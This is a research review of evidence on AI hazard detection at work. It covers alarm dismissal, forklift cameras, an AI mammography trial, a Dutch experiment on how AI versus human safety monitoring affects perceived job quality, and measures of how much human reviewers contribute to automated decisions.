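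### Dismissed alarms and lost alarms

An alarm can fail because someone wrongly dismisses it or because nobody notices it among many others, and the two failures need different remedies. Cutting the number of alarms would have helped at Milford Haven. It might have done little at Marshall, because the NTSB found that leak alarms on Line 6B were already rare. The staff had learned to distrust such alarms from experience with starting and stopping pipelines generally, and each operator controlled several lines. Fewer false alarms across the network might have helped, as the experiments on dismissed alarms suggest, but fewer alarms on Line 6B alone would not have changed what the analyst believed.

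The better remedy for wrong dismissals is to restrict who can dismiss an alarm and on what evidence. Enbridge could have required confirmation from a source independent of the leak-detection software, such as someone at the site, before anyone restarted the line. When operators face a flood of alarms, the remedy is to group related alarms, rank them by urgency and show the state of the whole plant on one screen. If operators still cannot keep up, an automatic shutdown is safer than another alarm, as long as the shutdown doesn't create a worse hazard.

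The records also differ. When an operator dismisses an alarm, the record can include a name, a time and a reason, and at Marshall the telephone recordings preserved the whole argument. In an alarm flood, the log may show only that the alarm sounded and that someone pressed "acknowledge", perhaps along with 20 others. An investigator may be unable to tell whether the operator read it, which makes it hard to judge the operator fairly. Managers who want to find weak points before an accident can sample dismissed alarms and check whether the reasons were good, but they can't do this for alarms that operators never considered.

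### AI cameras and injury records

The accident reports show how review can fail, but not how often it succeeds. An evaluation that compared injuries with and without AI cameras in factories or warehouses could help, but none published in 2025 or 2026 appears to do this and also report alert counts. The customer examples for the Irish system described earlier don't provide this evidence either.

Suppliers and employers can easily count alerts, but the count depends on the detector's settings as well as on the danger. A falling count may be a sign of progress if drivers slow down and pedestrians stay out of the truck lanes. It can also fall because a new rack blocks the camera, the lens gets dirty, or the factory has fewer orders and its trucks drive less. Workers may also learn which corners the camera covers and take their shortcuts elsewhere.

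An accurate count of encounters can still mislead, because some are much more dangerous than others. In an invented example, a factory has 1,000 encounters a month. In 900 of them, someone walks past a slow truck in full view, with a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of injury. The other 100 happen at a blind corner, where the chance is 1 in 10,000. If a campaign eliminates 800 of the low-risk encounters and none at the corner, alerts fall by 80% but expected injuries fall by only 7%. A mirror or barrier that eliminated the 100 encounters at the corner would reduce alerts by 10% and expected injuries by 92%.

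Injury counts can also mislead. A factory that averages two forklift injuries a year has about a 14% chance of an injury-free year by luck alone. If the manager buys cameras after an unusually bad year with five injuries, there will be two the next year on average even if the cameras do nothing, so injuries will seem to have fallen by 60%.

A single site therefore can't quickly show whether the cameras reduce injuries. An evaluation would need roughly 50 injuries before the cameras were installed and about 25 afterwards to have an 80% chance of detecting a halving of the injury rate by the usual statistical standard. At two injuries per site per year, that means following about 25 sites for a year before and a year after. If employers switched on the warnings at different sites in random order, evaluators would be less likely to mistake a general decline in injuries for an effect of the cameras.

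The truck study offers one useful model because its monitor first ran silently, which provided a baseline before the warnings started. A factory would also need people to check a sample of the video that the software did not flag, to estimate how many hazards it missed. To isolate the effect of human review, some sites would have to send warnings directly while others sent them through a reviewer. The truck study lacked this comparison, which is the one an employer most needs when choosing between AI-only detection and alert review.

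### Breast-screening trials

The strongest outcome evidence for combining people and AI in any detection task comes from medicine, not industry. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to the usual reading by two radiologists or to screening with AI. AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows* explains that the AI scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores up to 9 and two read those with a score of 10, and the AI also helped them find suspicious areas. The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, meaning those diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years of a woman's last one. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI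 and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). This met the trial's standard for being no worse than ordinary screening, but it doesn't establish the 12% reduction in AusDoc's headline. Screening found 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without, and the rate of false alarms was the same. These figures imply about 76 more cancers found at screening but only about 11 fewer interval cancers, so some of the extra cancers might not have caused symptoms before the next screening. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* adds that radiologists had 44% less reading to do. According to AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*, no other randomised trial of AI-supported mammography had reported results when MASAI's came out. MASAI supports using AI to direct human attention, but it did not test AI-only screening or alert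 review, because a radiologist still read every mammogram.

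## How the arrangement changes perceived risk and the experience of the job

A factory where supervisors walk the floor can feel very different to work in from one where cameras and sensors track every worker all day, even if both have the same injury rate. The main evidence on how people judge such arrangements is the Dutch survey experiment mentioned at the start, which Viliana Milanova and Milena Nikolova of the University of Groningen registered in October 2025. *Let Me Check on You* (Nikolova, 2026) reports the results on job quality.

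### Three safety systems for one factory job

The respondents belonged to the LISS panel, a random sample of Dutch households whose members answer monthly questionnaires for payment. The researchers invited 2,775 people in October and November 2025, and 2,172 completed the survey. Their average age was about 55, and roughly half were working.

All respondents first read about the same man, a 40-year-old who works 40 hours a week on an assembly line in a large factory. The work is noisy and often involves heavy loads and long periods of standing, and he sometimes has to hurry to meet a deadline. The factory obeys the safety laws, maintains its machines and provides training and protective equipment. Respondents rated this job on seven-point scales and chose a fair monthly wage.

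They then read that the factory was introducing a new safety system. A computer had assigned each person to one of three versions:

| System | Who watches | Who warns the workers | Respondents |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-only | AI, through cameras and wearables such as helmets with sensors | The AI | 733 |
| Human-only | Trained supervisors who regularly walk the floor | The supervisors | 723 |
| Hybrid | The AI, with the same cameras and wearables, and supervisors who regularly walk the floor | The supervisors, who also review the AI's alerts | 716 |

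All three systems looked for the same hazards, including tired or overheated workers, faulty machines, slippery floors and missing protective equipment. Each description also included a promise that the company would use the data only for safety. Respondents then rated the job again and answered questions about the system.

Nikolova's main regression predicts a person's second rating from the first rating and the system that the person read about:

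second rating = *α* + *β*₁ × AI-only + *β*₂ × hybrid + *γ* × first rating + error

"AI-only" is 1 for people who read about that system and 0 for everyone else, and "hybrid" works the same way. The coefficient *β*₁ is how much higher or lower the second rating was under AI-only than under human supervisors, among people who started with the same opinion of the job, and *β*₂ is the same comparison for the hybrid. Because people were assigned descriptions at random, these differences are effects of the descriptions rather than of who read them.

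The results are in standard deviations, a measure of how widely the answers spread:

| Rating | AI-only compared with human-only | Hybrid compared with human-only |
|---|---|---|
| The worker's job satisfaction | −0.15 | −0.12 |
| How meaningful he finds the job | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| How socially useful he finds the job | −0.10 | −0.10 |
| Fair wage | −0.02 | −0.04 |
| System's respect for workers' dignity | −0.39 | −0.37 |
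| System's respect for workers' privacy | −0.44 | −0.43 |
| System's effectiveness in improving safety | −0.08 | +0.03 |

The last three rows compare simple averages because participants couldn't rate the system before reading about it. Only the differences in wages and effectiveness were too small to distinguish from chance at the usual 5% level. The effects on job satisfaction, meaning and social usefulness changed little when Nikolova left out people who had misunderstood the descriptions or rushed through the survey.

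The effects on job satisfaction and meaning are small. A drop of 0.15 standard deviations is about a sixth of a point on the seven-point scale, as if one respondent in six had chosen an answer one point lower. The effects on dignity and privacy are about three to four times as large, though the two groups' answers overlapped a great deal. If the answers were normally distributed, then in about 61% of random pairs the person who read about human supervisors would rate dignity higher than the person who read about the system, compared with 50% if the system made no difference.

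All these figures compare the AI systems with human supervisors, not with the factory before the change. So job satisfaction could have risen in all three groups, but least where AI was involved.

### Cameras or AI?

Nikolova describes the three versions as differing only in whether AI, people or both do the monitoring. But the AI versions also had cameras and helmets that track workers' bodies, while the human supervisors only walked around and looked. Some or all of the loss of privacy may therefore come from the equipment. A supervisor who watched the same cameras from a control room might have scored just as badly on privacy. A fourth version, with the same equipment but no AI, would have helped to separate the effect of the AI from that of the equipment.

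If people object to filming and body sensors, a factory could fit its forklifts with radar, which detects obstacles without recording faces. Radar would help less if they object to having a machine judge their safety.

The equipment may also explain why the hybrid was rated almost the same as AI-only, even though it kept the supervisors. Nikolova had expected it to score between AI-only and human-only, since a supervisor offers guidance and contact with another person. Earlier work by Nikolova and a colleague found that good relationships at work contribute more to a sense of meaning than competence or autonomy does. There is some reason to worry about losing this contact. In EU-OSHA's *OSH Pulse* (2025), the survey of EU workers described earlier, 30% said that the digital technology in their main job leaves them working in isolation.

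Respondents may have liked having a person check the AI's alerts but disliked having both the AI and a supervisor watch the worker, and these two effects may have cancelled out. The experiment can't show whether this happened or isolate the effect of alert review, because the hybrid combined review with continuous AI monitoring and independent checks. Testing review alone would require two groups with the same cameras and no patrols, one in which the AI warns workers directly and one in which a person has to confirm each alert.

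The sample was also too small to detect a slight advantage for the hybrid. According to the AEA RCT Registry entry, about 700 people per group would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.18 standard deviations. Taking the first ratings into account made the test more sensitive, and the published standard errors suggest that the smallest detectable difference was nearer 0.13. The difference in job satisfaction between AI-only and hybrid was 0.03, which would have required about 10,000 people per group to detect.

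By the same rough calculation, the hybrid's true advantage in job satisfaction could be as large as 0.12, enough to remove most of the loss, or slightly negative. The result is firmer for dignity and privacy, where the hybrid could plausibly make up no more than about a third of the loss. It is therefore fair to conclude that adding supervisors did not solve the privacy problem, but it may have affected job satisfaction.

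### A placebo that moved

The registration lists the job's importance to society as a placebo, meaning an outcome that the safety system should not affect, because an assembly line makes the same products however slippery floors are detected. But respondents thought the worker would find his job less socially useful under both AI systems, by about 0.10 standard deviations.

Nikolova suggests that people did not distinguish sharply between a useful job and a meaningful one, and the two ratings were indeed closely correlated (0.82). A less favourable reading is that mentioning AI made people slightly more negative about everything. The drop in meaning was hardly larger than the drop in the placebo, so it is weak evidence that AI monitoring makes work less meaningful in particular. The effects on dignity and privacy are too large for general negativity to explain fully.

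The wage results are another reason for caution. Respondents did not think the worker deserved more pay under AI, although economists usually expect people to want more pay for a worse job. The estimates rule out an average increase of more than about €15 a month for AI-only detection. Respondents may have thought of wages as payment for output, as Nikolova suggests, or they may not have considered the job much worse. The survey also offered wages in bands of €500, which probably encouraged people to repeat their first answer.

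### From a hypothetical job to a real one

Respondents spent about nine minutes imagining someone else's job. A real worker would learn how often the system gives false alarms, whether the helmet is comfortable and whether managers keep their promise about the data. That experience could weaken or strengthen the reaction. For example, if a manager used the footage to discipline someone for a long break, the effect on privacy would probably be larger than in the experiment.

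Evidence from people who actually work with AI is milder, although it doesn't concern safety systems. Nikolova cites a German study in which working with AI lowered job satisfaction by only about 0.05 standard deviations. In a survey of nearly 5,000 British employees, those who used AI software reported more meaningful work and more autonomy, but more job insecurity. Workers may well experience software that helps them with a task differently from software that monitors them.

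About half of the Dutch respondents were not working, but their answers did not differ reliably from those of working respondents. Education may matter more than employment status. AI-only detection reduced expected job satisfaction by 0.24 among people without higher education and by 0.07 among those with it, but this difference was not statistically reliable. If the difference is real, it is important because assembly-line workers more often lack higher education.

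Dutch workers are also less likely than average to worry that their work could seriously harm them. In the 2023 World Risk Poll, which Nikolova analysed, 27% had this worry, compared with 51% across all the countries surveyed. People in more dangerous workplaces might accept a greater loss of privacy in exchange for protection.

### The unpublished test of perceived risk

The experiment also measured perceived risk. Before and after the change, respondents rated how safe, risky, stressful and physically demanding the job was, and how likely it was to lead to accidents or to physical or mental health problems. After the change, they also said how far they trusted the system to prevent accidents. This part is Study 1 in the registration. Nikolova's *Technological change and occupational safety* lists perceived safety, stress and trust among the effects the experiment would identify.

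As of December 2026, Milanova and Nikolova do not appear to have published the results of their direct test of whether AI-only, human-only and hybrid detection change perceived risk. Neither the discussion paper nor Nikolova's journal version of *Let Me Check on You* includes them.

The rating of effectiveness is the nearest substitute. It suggests that people would expect roughly the same protection from all three systems. The one hint of a difference is that respondents rated the hybrid about 0.11 standard deviations more effective than AI-only. This gap is roughly twice its standard error, so chance alone would produce one as large about 4% of the time. It deserves little weight because it is one of several possible comparisons and Nikolova did not report it. If the difference is real, adding a person reassures people slightly about safety but does little to reassure them about privacy.

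Someone might consider a system very effective and still find the job more frightening after reading a list of the dangers it looks for. All three descriptions contained much the same list, so this effect should cancel out when the groups are compared with each other. It would not cancel out when ratings from before and after the change are compared, and no group kept the old arrangement. When the results appear, the differences between the groups will therefore be more informative than the changes within them.

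The answers will concern perceptions, not the number of hazards detected. The descriptions gave no hit rates or false-alarm rates, so respondents could not tell a good detector from a bad one.

### Full and partial automation in office decisions

Experiments on other workplace decisions give some indirect evidence. *Application of artificial intelligence* (Klein, Depping and colleagues, 2023), an online study of 221 people in Germany, compared decisions that software made alone with decisions that a person also checked. The software assessed employees' performance in one scenario and assigned employees to a sales campaign in the other.

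A human check made no statistically significant difference to average trust for either the performance assessments (4.09 with a check, 4.25 without) or the assignments (4.10 with a check, 3.89 without). However, the study was small, and the assignment result is compatible with a moderate preference for the human check, of up to nearly half a standard deviation.

Everyone also read in the descriptions that the software had passed tests and was intelligent, reliable and transparent, which removes much of the reason for wanting a person to check it. Workers in a real factory would have to judge its reliability themselves. They would also have more to lose from a missed warning about a forklift, which can break a leg, than from a badly chosen assignment.

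Klein and colleagues measured perceived risk only to compare two fully automated hiring decisions, a job offer and an interview invitation, and found no significant difference. An earlier Dutch study that they built on compared AI with human experts in media, health and justice. Overall, people saw no more risk in the AI's decisions than in the experts', and they saw less when the stakes were high. These results count against assuming that people always find a decision riskier when no human takes part, but they don't show that workers feel equally safe with AI-only and hybrid hazard detection.

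### What workers say about decisions without human oversight

Industrial workers have answered more direct questions, mostly in surveys for companies that sell safety software. SafetyCulture, one such company, commissioned an online survey of 1,003 British workers whose jobs require them to be physically present. The fieldwork took place in March and April 2025 and covered five sectors. Automation Magazine's *New findings released for this week's World Day for Safety and Health* (2025) gives the results for manufacturing, and Builders Merchants News (2025) gives those for construction:

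| Response | Manufacturing | Construction |
|---|---|---|
| Trust AI and automation to keep them safe at work | 80% | 78% |
| Trust AI to provide insights or instructions, but not to make decisions | 57% | 58% |
| Worry about machines making decisions without human oversight | 40% | 38% |
| Worry that unreliable technology could create hazards | 36% | 30% |
| Worry about job losses | 61% | 45% |

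Warehouse News (2025) reports that 33% of logistics workers worried about decisions made without human oversight. If each sector had about 200 respondents, the margin of error would be around seven percentage points, so the three sectors may not really differ on this question.

Most workers surveyed trust AI to keep them safe but not to make decisions, perhaps because they think of a warning as information. A driver who hears a horn because someone is behind a rack still decides whether to brake, but when software stops the truck or sends a tired driver home, it has made the decision. If that is how they see it, workers might readily accept AI-only warnings and want a person involved mainly in what happens next. This is a guess, because the survey did not ask about specific systems.

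Respondents were much less optimistic in a survey for another supplier, Rapid Global. HSM's *AI is safety opportunity, but UK workers unconvinced* (2025) reports that only 16% of the 503 workers surveyed believed AI would reduce safety risks, compared with 36% of the 504 managers responsible for safety.

The gap between 80% and 16% is probably due largely to the questions, because being willing to trust a technology is different from expecting it to reduce risk. In the SafetyCulture survey, too, only 30% of manufacturing workers thought that AI would make work safer by spotting risks that people might miss. Neither survey supports a precise estimate of workers' confidence, and both companies stand to gain from showing either that workers welcome AI or that employers need help persuading them.

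Workers may also not know what their employer uses. In the Rapid Global survey, 32% of managers said their business already used AI for safety, but only 8% of workers saw any evidence of it, though the two groups did not necessarily come from the same companies. Still, a camera system is unlikely to make people feel safer, or more closely watched, if they think it is ordinary security equipment.

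Public surveys without a commercial sponsor show the same split between safety and surveillance as the Dutch experiment. In Eurobarometer's *Artificial Intelligence and the future of work* (2025), based on interviews from April and May 2024, 67% of Europeans viewed digital technologies that improve workers' safety positively, while 63% viewed using them to monitor workers negatively. The forklift cameras both improve safety and monitor workers. In the same survey, 82% wanted rules to protect workers' privacy, 77% wanted workers to have a part in designing and adopting the technology, and 74% wanted a ban on fully automated decisions.

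Taken literally, such a ban would cover automatic brakes, which few respondents probably had in mind. Eurobarometer also asked about hiring, performance assessment and dismissal, where taking a few days to involve a person does no harm. In hazard detection, involving a person can use up the time someone needs to get out of the way.

### Whether people take more risks when they feel protected

Workers who feel safer under a new system may behave less carefully, which psychologists call risk compensation. In Purdue University's *With so much safety training, hazard abatement and personal protective equipment*, the civil engineer Jesus de la Garza compares it to a thermostat. People have a level of risk they find comfortable, and when someone makes them safer, they tend to take more risks until they are back at that level.

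De la Garza and colleagues tested the idea by simulating roof work. Clemson University's *The safer you feel, the less safely you might behave* describes how participants fixed shingles to a real roof with a 27-degree slope while a virtual scene made them feel 20 feet (6 metres) above the ground. They worked with no protection, with a harness that would stop a fall, and with both the harness and a guardrail. Sensors on the head and ankles tracked their movements.

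With more protection, participants stepped closer to the edge, leaned over it and spent more time exposed to a fall. Their risk-taking rose by up to 55%. The participants were students without roofing experience who knew they could not really fall six metres, so experienced roofers might behave differently.

If people expose themselves to a danger 55% more often, protection still makes them safer overall as long as it prevents more than about 35% of the injuries that each exposure would otherwise cause (1.55 × 0.65 is about 1). A good guardrail should easily prevent more than that.

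A warning system has a smaller margin. In the forklift example, the software detected 90 of 100 hazards. If pedestrians walked into the trucks' path 55% more often, it would detect about 140 of 155 hazards and miss about 15. That is still far better than having no warnings, provided people can act on them. But if only 30% of the warnings came early enough to prevent an injury, the software would prevent only 27% of injuries per exposure, and total injuries would rise by about 13%.

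The roofing result may not carry over to detection systems. Participants could see the guardrail and feel the harness all the time, whereas a worker may forget about a camera on the ceiling. Unlike a guardrail, a warning works only if someone hears it and reacts. A detector also reminds people of danger every time it sounds, which might make them more careful.

The automatic stop is the closest counterpart to the guardrail. Pedestrians who have often seen trucks brake by themselves may start stepping in front of them, expecting them to stop. No experiment seems to have compared risk-taking under AI-only, human-only and hybrid detection, so it is unknown whether a human reviewer would make this more or less common.

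Risk compensation is also different from reliance. A worker who stops looking both ways before crossing a truck lane is relying on the system, while one who starts taking a shortcut down the lane is compensating for it. Reliance makes people less likely to notice hazards but leaves the number of hazards about the same, whereas compensation creates new ones. The alarm experiments described earlier tested reliance, and their participants could not put themselves in more danger.

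People can also become less careful because they get used to frequent warnings. In *Road Construction Workers' Boredom Susceptibility, Habituation to Warning Alarms, and Accident Proneness*, Kim, Yan and colleagues used virtual reality to study workers' habituation to construction vehicle alarms, which they describe as a major cause of accidents in which vehicles hit workers on foot. Habituated workers have heard the alarm many times without coming to harm, so it no longer gets their attention. They may not feel protected at all. Fewer false alarms should reduce habituation but could make risk compensation worse by giving people more confidence in the system.

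Workers can also feel both watched and safe. EHS Today's *Benefits and Risks of Safety Technology* summarises a 2025 report that found wearables may increase both stress and complacency, depending on how employers use them. A worker might resent the sensor in their helmet and still rely on it to detect approaching trucks.

Field evidence on any of this is scarce, partly because of how employers adopt the technology. Lloyd's Register Foundation (2025) reports that organisations are less likely to measure a technology's effects on safety when they introduce it for other reasons, such as productivity, and that some employers are reluctant to share data. But a factory could gather useful evidence at little cost. During a silent period like the one in the truck study, someone could count how often people walk in the truck lanes and ask workers how dangerous the floor feels. Repeating both after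 the warnings start would show whether people feel safer and whether they take more shortcuts.

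## How much a reviewer contributes, and how responsible reviewers feel

How hazard detection is divided between AI and people determines how much a supervisor's own judgment matters. In *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, Douer and Meyer (2018) proposed a score between 0 and 1 for this contribution, which they call causal responsibility.

### Entropy and the responsibility score

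The measure relies on entropy, which expresses in bits how uncertain something is. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit. If a coin lands on heads 90% of the time, its entropy is only 0.47 bits, because "heads" is usually a correct guess. A coin with two heads has an entropy of zero. The general formula is

*H*(*X*) = −Σ *p*(*x*) log₂ *p*(*x*)

where *p*(*x*) is the probability of each possible result. For the 90% coin, this gives 0.9 × 0.152 + 0.1 × 3.322 = 0.47.

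In Douer and Meyer's notation, *X* is the reviewer's action (to warn or not to warn) and *Y* is the system's output (an alert or silence). *H*(*X*/*Y*) is the uncertainty about the reviewer's action that remains for someone who already knows the system's output. Responsibility is the remaining uncertainty as a share of the total:

*Resp*(*X*) = *H*(*X*/*Y*) / *H*(*X*)

Suppose the system gives an alert half the time, and the reviewer follows it 90% of the time, whether or not it gives an alert. The reviewer then issues a warning in half of all cases, so *H*(*X*) is 1 bit. Someone who knows the system's output can predict the reviewer's action correctly 90% of the time, so *H*(*X*/*Y*) is 0.47 bits and the score is 0.47. A reviewer who follows the system 99% of the time scores 0.08, and one who always follows it scores zero.

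The score measures how independent a reviewer's actions are of the system's output. It isn't the share of decisions that the reviewer changes, which is only 10% in the first case. It also doesn't measure skill, and it shows little about whether the reviewer helps. A reviewer who ignores the system and tosses a coin scores 1, the maximum. A reviewer who always does the opposite of what the system indicates scores zero because their actions are perfectly predictable, even though they cause every error that a correct system would have avoided. A perfect observer who works beside a perfect system and never looks at it also scores zero, because the two always agree.

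The same problem arises in the forklift factory. The reviewer there can act only on alerts, and confirms about 121 of the 288, including 81 real hazards. This gives a score of 0.30. A reviewer who picked 121 alerts at random would also score 0.30, but would confirm only about 38 real hazards. A reviewer who dismissed every alert would have no score, because *H*(*X*) would be zero and the formula would divide zero by zero.

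A manager can calculate the score from a log of alerts and responses without finding out which alerts were true. Because the score doesn't account for whether alerts were true, it can't replace a hit rate.

### When the system is much better than the person

Douer and Meyer also calculated the score of an ideal operator, who knows their own accuracy and the system's and combines the information from both in the best possible way. This score falls as the system becomes more sensitive and rises with the operator's own sensitivity. In their main example, an autonomous weapon that involves an operator before it fires, the score drops below 20% once the system is more than twice as sensitive as the operator.

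Those figures assume that the operator and the system's designers agree about how bad each kind of error is. If the designers set a threshold very different from the one the operator would want, the operator should rely on the system less. With a system three times as sensitive as the operator, the ideal score is under 10% when the thresholds match and 40% to 50% when they differ more than tenfold.

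The model does not include time, so it gives the same score to a system that waits for the operator's approval and one that goes ahead unless the operator stops it. That difference can determine whether a forklift warning arrives in time.

Douer, Redlich and Meyer (2019), in *Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker*, applied the measure to a cheese factory in Israel, where the danger was to milk rather than people. When a sensor indicates that a container is empty, the control-room operator presses a button to flush it with detergent. About once a month, one of the 30 sensors does this wrongly, and flushing the container ruins the milk. But true alerts are so common that 99.975% of all alerts are correct.

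The operators estimated that they could tell from memory whether a container was empty 90% of the time. Flushing a container that still holds milk costs 5,040 shekels on average, while walking over to check an empty one costs 750 shekels in lost production. Even when the operator suspects a false alert, there is still a 99.8% chance that the container is empty, so flushing it has an expected cost of about 11 shekels, compared with 748 for checking. The ideal operator therefore always obeys the alert and scores zero, although managers at the factory disagreed.

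The score of zero assumes that the operator's memory is equally reliable every time. A full container lasts about four hours, so an operator who clearly remembers filling it 30 minutes ago has unusually strong evidence that the alert is false. By the factory's figures, checking becomes worthwhile when the operator's evidence favours a full container by about 600 to 1. A memory that is right 90% of the time provides only 9 to 1, but a clear recent memory could plausibly reach 600 to 1. An operator who checked in those few cases and obeyed every other alert would score slightly above zero and save some milk.

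### The quality-control experiments

*Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) tested how closely real people match the ideal. Sixty students in Tel Aviv acted as a factory's quality inspector. Each item appeared as a rectangle. The 40% of items that were defective tended to be taller, but the heights overlapped. A red or green light showed whether an automatic system had classified the item as defective. The students gained a point for each correct decision, lost one for rejecting a good item and lost two for accepting a defective one.

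Every student worked with two systems. The less accurate one flagged 69% of defective items and 31% of good ones, and the more accurate one flagged 87% and 13%. The researchers also controlled how well the students could judge for themselves. For half the students, the heights of good and defective items overlapped so much that they could at best match the less accurate system. The others could match the more accurate one.

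After the students did a practice round with each system, the researchers calculated each student's score from 50 decisions. They also asked the students how much they had relied on the system and whether they could have done as well without it, and combined each student's answers into a self-rating.

| Student's own ability | System | Ideal score | Measured score | Self-rating (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
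| Low | Less accurate | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| Low | More accurate | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| High | Less accurate | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| High | More accurate | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |

The largest gap is in the second row. These students should have followed the system almost all the time, but they often overruled it, which made the results slightly worse. Together with the system they reached a sensitivity of 2.0, compared with 2.3 for the system alone. With a neutral threshold, that is the difference between about 84% and 87% correct decisions.

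The finding seems robust. In a second experiment, 30 new students scored 43% under the same conditions. In *Judging One's Own or Another Person's Responsibility in Interactions With Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2022), another 30 students scored 49% while a fellow student watched.

Douer and Meyer conclude that people overestimate their own ability, but the ratings only partly support this. In the 2022 experiment, students rated their own ability at 4.3 out of 7 and an equally accurate system at about 3.6, so they did overrate themselves. But in the second experiment of 2019, students rated the more accurate system at 5.9 and themselves at 4.1, so they evidently knew it was better, yet they still overruled it too often. Perhaps they did not realise how little their own judgment could add, or perhaps they found it dull to just follow the system.

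Students' self-ratings correlated at 0.94 with their measured scores across the six conditions of the two 2019 experiments, and Douer and Meyer infer that people judge their own contribution quite accurately. The correlation shows that students knew when they had contributed more or less, but not whether they knew how much, because nobody can say what score a rating of 2.5 should correspond to. The ratings also depended more on how good the system seemed than on how much the student had contributed. A reviewer who works with an impressive system might therefore feel that they contribute little, even while overruling it fairly often.

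The second experiment also tested a system with a much lower threshold for flagging items. All 30 students had low ability, and both systems had the higher sensitivity. The system with the lower threshold flagged 99.6% of defective items and 65% of good ones, so about half of its red lights and 99% of its green lights were correct. The students' measured score with this system was 85%, twice their score with the other one, and their average self-rating rose from 2.3 to 4.2. The ideal score was also much higher with this system, at 73%, because someone had to sort the true alerts from the false ones.

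The students responded almost ideally to the red lights but trusted the green ones far too little. Similarly, people in the alarm experiments described earlier stopped relying on silence after many false alarms. A factory could therefore make its reviewers more important, and make them feel more important, by giving them a detector that raises far too many alerts, so a high score is not a goal in itself.

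Defects were also very common in these experiments, and the students learned immediately whether each decision was right. Douer and Meyer expect people to contribute less when what they are looking for is rare, as it is in most workplaces.

### Judging a single decision

The score is an average over many decisions, so an investigator can't use it to work out how much a reviewer contributed to a single accident. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (Douer and Meyer, 2023) proposes two further measures for single cases. One estimates how much of the information behind the decision came from the person, and the other estimates how reasonable the decision was at the time.

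In one example, a system flags a case as a signal, a person dismisses the alert, and the alert turns out to be correct. Signals make up 20% of cases. Given the system's accuracy, its alert alone implies a 72% chance of a signal. But the person has seen strong evidence to the contrary, which alone would imply a 1% chance. Combining the two correctly gives an 8% chance of a signal.

The first measure compares how far this combined estimate lies from each of the separate ones. Let *D* be a standard distance between two sets of probabilities, which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they have nothing in common. The person's share is

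*D*(combined, system only) / [*D*(combined, system only) + *D*(combined, person only)]

Because 8% is much closer to the person's 1% than to the system's 72%, the person's share is 79%, even though the system is generally more accurate.

For the second measure, the example assigns 10 points to a correct decision, −10 to a false alarm and −20 to a miss. The expected value of dismissing the alert is 0.92 × 10 − 0.08 × 20 = 7.6, and that of confirming it is −8.4. Dismissing was the better choice, so it counts as fully reasonable, with a value of 1. Blame would be hard to justify because the person acted sensibly, even though they supplied most of the information and missed a real signal.

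How reasonable it is to dismiss the alert depends heavily on the points. If a miss loses 1,000 points instead of 20, which is closer to the stakes when a person may be in a truck's path, dismissing the alert has an expected value of about −71, compared with −8.4 for confirming it. The same dismissal then becomes almost completely unreasonable, because an 8% chance of hitting someone is far too high to ignore.

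The measure also depends on the choice of units, which is harder to defend. For an action that isn't the best available, it equals *e*^(−*L*), where *L* is the expected loss compared with the best action. If the loss is £500, the result is 0.61 with *L* in thousands of pounds and practically zero with *L* in pounds. The measure reliably identifies the better action, but its intermediate values mean little unless everyone agrees on a scale beforehand.

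An investigator would also need to know what the reviewer saw. The camera image may survive, but it can't show whether the reviewer noticed the boot sticking out from behind the rack. The calculation is probably most useful for making an investigator write down how likely the hazard seemed before the accident and how bad each error would have been, instead of reasoning backwards from the injury.

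### Supervising a drone with fewer choices

The students in the quality-control experiments could always overrule the system. The best evidence on what happens when people lose that freedom comes from drone supervision, not from industry. In *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), 274 people recruited online supervised a simulated delivery drone. Each watched ten short flight videos. Thirty seconds into each video, a sound signalled a critical situation, such as bad weather or a broken camera. Ten seconds later the video stopped, and the person had up to seven seconds to choose one of six actions or reject them all.

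A simulated AI greyed out the actions it classified as unsafe. This left participants with six, four, two or one action to choose from, depending on their group. In the first nine flights, the correct action was always available. In the tenth, every action led to a crash, so that all participants experienced at least one crash. They then rated on a seven-point scale how much they agreed that they had been responsible for the crash.

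People who could select only one action felt less responsible than those in each of the other groups. They also felt they had done less to cause the crash and understood it less well. Felt responsibility did not differ significantly among people with two, four and six actions, though a small difference could have gone undetected.

The results for accuracy over the first nine flights followed the same pattern. Only the people with one action decided more accurately, and they also decided faster. Their accuracy is unsurprising because the one action they could select was always correct. A real AI would sometimes leave only a wrong action, and the best people could do then would be to reject it. More surprisingly, cutting the choice from six actions to two didn't help, even though it raises the chance of guessing correctly from 17% to 50%. The AI removed the least suitable actions first, so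 it may mostly have removed actions that people wouldn't have chosen anyway.

Working with a machine does not seem, by itself, to make people feel less responsible. Kirchkamp and Strobel (2019) had people decide how to share money with either another person or a machine as their partner in the decision, and found no difference in how responsible or guilty they felt. Sharing money is very different from supervising a drone, but the result fits the idea that people feel less responsible mainly because they have lost the ability to choose.

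### A reviewer who can only confirm

Faas and colleagues conclude that designers can remove ineffective options without weakening people's sense of responsibility, as long as a meaningful choice remains. They warn that this could tempt designers to add pseudo-choices, which look like decisions but can't change the result. They argue that these choices make oversight neither effective nor morally responsible, and shouldn't satisfy a legal requirement for human oversight.

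Their own experiment suggests that the danger is greater than they acknowledge. In the last flight, no action could have prevented the crash, yet people who had two or more actions to choose from felt more responsible for it than people who had only one. This feeling was mistaken but understandable, because their choices had made a difference in the earlier flights and they could not have known that this one was different. People apparently respond to the appearance of choice, so a company could give its reviewers a second button that does nothing, and the reviewers might blame themselves after an accident.

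Alert reviewers can always choose "confirm" or "dismiss", but having two buttons doesn't determine which drone group they resemble. The people with one selectable action could also reject it, but they rarely did, and rejecting it could not save the drone. In a factory, dismissing a false alarm keeps the trucks moving. A reviewer with a clear image and enough time has a real choice, like the people with two actions.

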